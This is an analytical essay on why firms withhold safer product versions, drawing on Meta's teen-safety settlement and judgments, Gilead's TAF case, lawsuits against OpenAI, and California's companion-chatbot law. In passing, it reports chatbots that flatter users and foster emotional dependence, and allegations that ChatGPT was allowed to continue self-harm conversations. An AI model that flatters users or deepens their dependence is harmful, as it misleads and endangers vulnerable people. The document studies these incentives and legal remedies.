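False alarms are a serious problem for some safeguards. A participant in Blackwell's workshops said that in one of the largest sets of labeled posts, about a third of labelers disagreed even about posts rated toxic. A classifier trained on such labels will make decisions that many users consider wrong. Managers could reasonably reject it, unless they routinely launch systems that are just as error-prone but increase engagement.

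Respect for user choice is easiest to test as an explanation when the safeguard itself gives someone a choice. It is a poor explanation for Meta's refusal of parental controls and a better one for OpenAI's menu of personalities. Serving cost, unlike the other explanations, is a commercial reason. A delay due to serving cost can meet the three-part test, but a firm that waits for computing to get cheaper, as Anthropic did with its filters, isn't trying to keep people hooked.

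A complete log of launch decisions would help distinguish these explanations better than any single memo. Suppose Wren tests 40 safety changes with similar benefits, false-alarm rates and serving costs, and half of them lower retention. Wren ships 15 of the 20 that don't lower retention but only six of the 20 that do. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, and the other three factors can't explain it because they are similar in both groups.

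Retention would then be the obvious explanation for the nine missing launches. Wren could still reply that lower retention revealed a flaw its other measures had missed, and a survey of the users who left could test that claim. The study of workplace injuries at firms that just met earnings forecasts used similar reasoning. It looked for a pattern across many firms instead of an admission from one. No AI developer has published a log that would allow such a comparison.

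### Which forms are most common, and where?

The 22 decisions consist of seven reversals, six delays, four weakened changes, three optional settings and two shelved projects. OpenAI has since released a watermark in the EU, so Facebook's false-news alerts are the only shelved project with no known release. Facebook may have shelved them because of political worries.

Firms probably weaken safeguards, delay them or make them optional more often than they shelve them outright. A team can usually find a milder version that reduces usage less, as Facebook's engineers did, and the firm can then announce progress. But this ranking deserves little confidence, because shelved projects are so hard to detect. If one in five of the weakened, delayed or optional changes becomes public but only one in fifty shelved projects does, the 13 known changes would represent 65 in total, and the two known shelved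 projects would represent 100.

The evidence is strongest for social media companies that depend on advertising. Meta almost certainly held back safer versions of its products for commercial reasons more than once. Other platforms with the same business model probably have too, though few of their records are public.

Companion apps may hold back safer versions just as often, since safeguards limit the attachment and sexual content that some customers pay for. This is mostly an inference from incentives. Public evidence does not show that any of the decisions about Replika, Character.AI, Grok or Meta's AI companions meets all three conditions.

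Firms probably hold back safer versions of general-purpose chatbots at least occasionally, especially when the safeguard reduces flattery or makes text easier to trace. Both probable cases come from OpenAI, so they are a poor guide to what other developers do.

Firms probably hold back safer versions less often for coding assistants and other business products, at least when the customer would bear the harm from a mistake. There is very little direct evidence either way. Firms also appear to hold back safeguards against weapons and hacking less often, and developers have accepted measurable losses to add them, but firms also have the most reason to publicize these safeguards.

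## Can liability, disclosure or shared rules change the decision?

Lawsuits can give a firm more reason to ship a safer version by raising the share of the harm it has to pay for. A rule that also binds competitors can reduce the usage or revenue a firm loses by adding a safeguard, because users who dislike the safeguard can't avoid it by switching to a competitor. Disclosure lets buyers, regulators and courts find out what a firm knew. Most of the evidence on how these remedies work comes from a drug company and Meta, since the cases against AI developers are newer.

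### A duty to sell the safer drug

The most direct remedy would be to make a firm liable for holding back a safer version. An estimated 24,000 patients asked California's courts to hold the drug company Gilead liable on these grounds, according to Word & Brown's *California's Highest Court Rules For Gilead In 'Duty To Innovate' Case* (2026).

Gilead won approval for its HIV drug TDF in 2001. Drugs of this type save many lives, but TDF can damage kidneys and bones. Gilead was also studying a related drug, TAF, which looked likely to fight the virus at a lower dose. In a 14-day trial, Gilead gave TAF to 20 people and TDF to 10. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, saying the two drugs did not seem different enough. It resumed in 2010 and won approval for TAF in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired.

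The patients call Gilead's explanation a pretext. They allege that Gilead knew TAF was safer, feared it would take sales from TDF, and timed TAF's release to keep customers once rivals could sell cheap copies of TDF. They believe TAF could have been on sale by 2006. If all this is true, the delay meets the three-part test. Gilead denies knowing that TAF was safer. It also says it expected a clearly better TAF to attract new patients and bring in an extra $1 billion between 2008 and 2013, so it would have had no reason to hold such a drug back. No court has decided what Gilead's motive was.

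People injured by a product normally have to prove that it was defective, but these patients did not claim that TDF was. They argued that a drug company must take reasonable care in deciding whether and when to sell an alternative it has already invented and knows to be safer and equally effective. California's Court of Appeal agreed in January 2024. It relied on a state law that makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care, and it saw no good reason to exempt drug companies. The court accepted that an endless duty to invent better products would be unworkable, but considered the duty the patients proposed much narrower.

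Gilead and its supporters objected that the duty would discourage research. Most drug candidates fail, so companies usually study backups alongside their main candidate. If a promising early result for a backup could later support a lawsuit, a company might stop studying backups, or delay its main drug until it had tested them all. It might also spend more on small improvements to existing drugs and less on diseases with no treatment.

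On August 3, 2026, the California Supreme Court ruled 6–1 for Gilead. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Groban (2026) wrote for the majority that drug companies owe users of a nondefective drug no duty of care when deciding whether and when to sell a possibly safer one. The majority reasoned that a company cannot know from early trials that a drug is safer. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter human trials win approval, and doctors may still prefer the older drug, as some do with TDF. The majority also took the warning about research seriously. Finishing TAF would have required large trials, and Gilead had put the cost of bringing it to market at about $100 million.

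Justice Kelli Evans dissented, calling the result "sweeping immunity". Evans objected that the majority had decided without a trial what Gilead could have known, even though juries already weigh complicated scientific evidence in malpractice and asbestos cases. Evans also thought the exception protected a company even after large clinical trials had shown that the alternative was safer. *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, emphasizes instead that the court's reasoning depends heavily on how little TAF had been tested.

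The court left open whether companies in other industries might owe such a duty. A chatbot firm would have a weaker defense than Gilead on some points. If Wren has finished a less flattering model and tested it against the current one with thousands of users, it knows much more than Gilead could have learned from 30 people in two weeks. Wren also doesn't need a regulator's approval or a doctor's prescription to give users the safer model. But the objection about research applies to chatbots too, because Wren could avoid the duty by never building or testing the safer model.

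The ruling leaves injured people another way to use a withheld version in court. They can claim that the product the firm sold had a defective design, and support that claim by showing that a better design was available. A finished safer version in the firm's files would be strong evidence of this.

### Making Meta pay in New Mexico

New Mexico won its case over the design of Facebook and Instagram without having to show that Meta had a finished safer version. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court (2026) heard the case in two phases. In the first, a jury found in March 2026 that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation. According to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026), the jurors found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had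 hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram.

In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled, without a jury, that Meta had created a public nuisance, which is conduct that harms the community at large. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million toward treatment for young people. Education Week (2026) reports that he compared the psychological harm to children with a factory's pollution. Pollution is also economists' standard example of an externality, and the ruling makes Meta pay part of a cost that families and the state had borne.

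Biedscheid also ordered Meta to limit users under 18 in New Mexico to 90 hours a month on its platforms, or about three hours a day, to add warnings, and to restrict its AI chatbots. But PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that Meta has no deadline for these changes and plans to appeal. The judge refused the state's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*.

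The orders to change the product may matter more than the money. A payment for past harm affects later decisions only if the firm expects to pay again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) points out that US tobacco companies covered the cost of their 1998 settlement by raising prices and went on selling much the same cigarettes. Most social media platforms are free, so they can't raise prices in the same way. A chatbot firm could raise its subscription price, though it would risk losing customers to rivals with no settlement to pay.

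Other courts may not accept the nuisance argument. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in November a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok. The plaintiffs were school districts, not a state, so the two rulings do not necessarily conflict. Still, a firm deciding whether to ship a safeguard can't predict with much confidence how much of the harm it will have to pay for.

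### The cases against OpenAI

In June 2026, OpenAI received a subpoena about sycophancy and retention. That October, states filed eight lawsuits against the company. No court has yet tested the states' claims, and a subpoena is only a demand for information.

The subpoena could still matter because of the records it requests. Those about sycophancy could show whether OpenAI knew that a less flattering model was safer, and those about retention could show what it expected to lose by releasing one. Launch reviews from after May 2025 could show whether OpenAI kept its promise that testers' concerns could block a launch. Subpoenaed records often stay confidential unless a case reaches court, so the public may have to wait for the lawsuits to learn what these records contain.

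Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their amended complaint alleges that OpenAI tried to increase engagement by loosening its rules on self-harm twice in the year before he died. According to the complaint, the model originally had to refuse conversations about self-harm, but in May 2024 OpenAI changed the rules so that the model would continue them. The complaint also alleges that in February 2025 the company moved suicide from its list of prohibited content to a group of topics that call for care.

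OpenAI denies that it caused the death. It says that ChatGPT urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

The family alleges that OpenAI reversed a safer policy for commercial reasons, but it isn't clear that the earlier policy was safer. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide may leave someone in crisis feeling rejected. One that keeps talking can encourage them to call for help, but they can also end up confiding only in the chatbot. To meet the three-part test, the family would need records, not just the order of events, showing that OpenAI had evidence for the stricter rule and dropped the rule partly to protect usage.

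Courts have also not resolved how product liability law applies to a chatbot's answers. In 2025 a federal judge allowed such claims against Character.AI to go ahead, but the company agreed to settle before trial.

### A settlement that depends on rivals

Even a firm that expects to pay for some of the harm may hold back a safeguard if it thinks users will move to a competitor. Meta made this argument in August 2026, when it announced that it had settled the states' lawsuit during the trial in Oakland. "When teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another," Meta wrote.

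Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the main settlement the same day, as MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reports.

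Under the settlement, users under 18 may spend up to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and they can't use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. except for messages. Only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers by default, which it had declined to do in 2021.

About $5.3 billion of the settlement money and a stricter set of limits depend on whether Meta's rivals TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound to "substantively equivalent obligations", according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). This can happen through their own settlements, state or federal law, or verified voluntary compliance. Meta's announcement mentions only TikTok and YouTube.

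| Term | If Meta is bound alone | If its rivals are bound too |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for teenagers | Two hours across both apps | One hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long Meta must keep both | Five years | Ten years |
| Meta's payments | About $12 billion | About $17 billion |

The stricter daily limit would cut Instagram time from two hours to one for a teenager who uses only that app, but a teenager who divides their time equally between Instagram and Facebook could still spend two hours a day on the two apps combined.

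The clause addresses a firm's fear of losing users to rivals if it adds a safeguard first. Wren, for example, holds back its safeguard because shipping it would lose $2 million in revenue and save $500,000. Suppose 80% of the lost revenue would come from users switching to a rival. If every rival had the same safeguard, Wren would lose only $400,000, so shipping it would leave Wren $100,000 better off.

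If only half the loss came from switching, Wren would still lose $1 million under a shared rule and would still hold back the safeguard. A shared rule therefore works best for safeguards that users would avoid by changing apps. OpenAI's text watermark is a good example, because the company surveyed users on how they would react if a rival did not have one. A shared rule does less to reduce the revenue lost to a time limit if teenagers who reach the limit put down their phones, as intended.

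A new competitor can undermine such an arrangement by attracting the users who dislike it. The settlement also allows for this by letting the condition about rivals lapse if a similar app has, for four months in a row, at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it. Without this provision, Meta might have refused the stricter limits for fear of having to keep them while a new competitor grew.

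The rivals seem unlikely to join voluntarily. By Meta's account, TikTok and YouTube would each have to limit teenagers' use of their apps and pay about $5.3 billion, the amount Meta is withholding. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Bansal and Hendrix that the terms offer Google and TikTok a "clear off-ramp" from future state lawsuits. Joining is worthwhile only if they expect those lawsuits to cost them more than the terms would. Meta would owe another $5.3 billion if they did join, so either it badly wants them bound by the same limits or it doesn't expect them to agree.

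Some critics think the settlement requires too little of Meta. The child advocacy group Fairplay told Fortune's Gioino that the settlement should have required Meta to turn off recommendation algorithms by default, and that it relies too much on parents and break reminders. Fairplay has good reason to doubt the reminders, because Take a Break achieved so little. But a daily limit that only a parent can lift should reach many more teenagers than an optional reminder did. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, objected that the settlement lacks his state's ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors.

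The payment is also much smaller per resident than New Mexico's two judgments. The full $17.1 billion comes to about $60 for each resident of the participating states, compared with about $440 in New Mexico. Meta may still get those judgments overturned on appeal, and the participating states gave up the chance of a larger award in return for certainty.

Other critics think the settlement goes too far. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, objects that Meta will have to estimate the age of every user, including adults. A teenager who wants looser limits must accept supervision by a parent, who can then see the usernames of everyone who messages the teenager. EFF argues that these rules ignore teenagers who use social media for schoolwork or activism, and that the states could press Meta to hide information about sexuality and abortion. Age checks will also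 make mistakes, and although the settlement eventually limits the share of 16- and 17-year-olds misclassified as adults to 10%, it sets no limit on how many adults can be misclassified as children.

A third objection is that Meta is using the states to burden its competitors. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* lists "regulatory capture via litigation" among the main criticisms. The objection has some merit, because Meta helped write terms that its rivals had no part in negotiating. But the same terms bind Meta, and an agreement that put no pressure on rivals would not reduce the disadvantage of moving first.

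The settlement's time limits do not cover AI chatbots, and chatbot makers have no known comparable agreement to limit flattery or emotional dependence. The closest equivalent is the EU's rule on marking AI text, which binds both OpenAI and its competitors.

### What firms have to reveal

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must publish their procedure for responding to talk of suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

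California's law partly works as a shared rule. Every operator must show minors a break reminder, so teenagers don't have to find a setting to get one, and no operator in the state loses users by being the only one to show it. But the law's disclosure requirements reveal little about safeguards that firms withhold. A rise in referrals could mean that a chatbot has become better at noticing distress or that more of its users are distressed. The number also doesn't show whether the firm tested a better procedure and rejected it.

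Under Meta's settlement, an independent auditor will have access to the company's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The audits run for five years, while most of the settlement's terms last ten.

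Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit whose members work on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The reports could still help the states enforce the settlement, but parents could not use them to see how safe each app is and choose between them.

The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). This could discourage announcements like Mosseri's 2021 blog post about break reminders, which left out how few teenagers used them.

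A disclosure rule aimed at holding back would require firms to publish, for each large test of a safety change, the effect on harm, the effect on usage and what the firm decided to do. Outsiders could then check the first two conditions of the three-part test directly and look for evidence of the third in the pattern of decisions. US drug law is a precedent. It requires companies to register most drug trials after the earliest phase when the trials begin and to report the results later, which makes it harder to hide disappointing results.

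Firms could reasonably object that detailed results could help people find a model's weak points or show competitors how to attract users, and that a two-week test can give a misleading picture of both harm and usage. An auditor could reduce these risks by reading the full records and publishing only totals, such as how many safety changes each firm tested, how many lowered usage, and how many of those the firm shipped.

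### The incentive not to study harm

The states' case against Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and communications, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Another firm could conclude that it is safer not to do such research, since it would then have no results to disclose and plaintiffs would have none to quote.

Meta stopped at least one study after getting unwelcome results, which it didn't publish. In 2020 it worked with the survey company Nielsen on Project Mercury, which measured what happened when people deactivated Facebook. According to the school districts' brief, people who stayed off Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. One of Meta's researchers wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

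Meta says it stopped the research because the method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, argued that the study showed only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after leaving it. Such studies do have this problem, because participants know they have quit and can't be given a placebo. But a flawed pilot is usually a reason to design a better study, and according to the brief, Meta ended the work instead.

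Lawsuits also revealed an email that Zuckerberg wrote in September 2021, soon after the Wall Street Journal reported on Instagram's research into teenage girls. He asked colleagues whether Meta should change its approach to research on social issues, and noted that Apple did not seem to study such problems. The email shows that Meta's chief executive saw a disadvantage in knowing more than other companies did, though it did not order anyone to stop the research, and executives may reasonably discuss whether research is worth the trouble it causes. Platformer later reported that Meta had sharply cut its internal research, which is consistent with Zuckerberg's concern, though general cost-cutting may also have contributed.

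Gilead's supporters made the same prediction about drug research, and Meta's history makes it more plausible. The problem arises when a firm pays much more for harm it studied than for harm it ignored, so it does not follow that courts should stop holding firms liable.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Wren's chatbot harms some users, and a cheap study would reveal whether it does. If the study found harm, Wren would fix the problem for $2 million, because ignoring it would lead to lawsuits costing $5 million. If the chatbot were harmful but Wren hadn't done the study, lawsuits would cost $1 million, because plaintiffs would have little evidence. Wren expects to pay $1 million if it does the study and $500,000 if it doesn't, so it doesn't do the study.

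Doubling the penalty for known harm to $10 million would not change Wren's decision, because Wren would already fix any harm it found. But if courts or regulators raised the cost of harm that Wren failed to look for to $3 million, not looking would cost Wren $1.5 million on average, and the study would be worth doing. A legal duty to test for foreseeable harms would have this effect. It would also cover failures such as HH, which OpenAI launched without a test for sycophancy.

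Independent research can fill part of the gap. Meta's settlement sets up a research foundation, and Meta will share data with it from users who consent. But those users may differ from the ones who don't, and data on how people use the current product can't show how they would respond to a safer one. That requires an experiment that gives some users the safer version, which outside researchers can rarely run without the firm's help.
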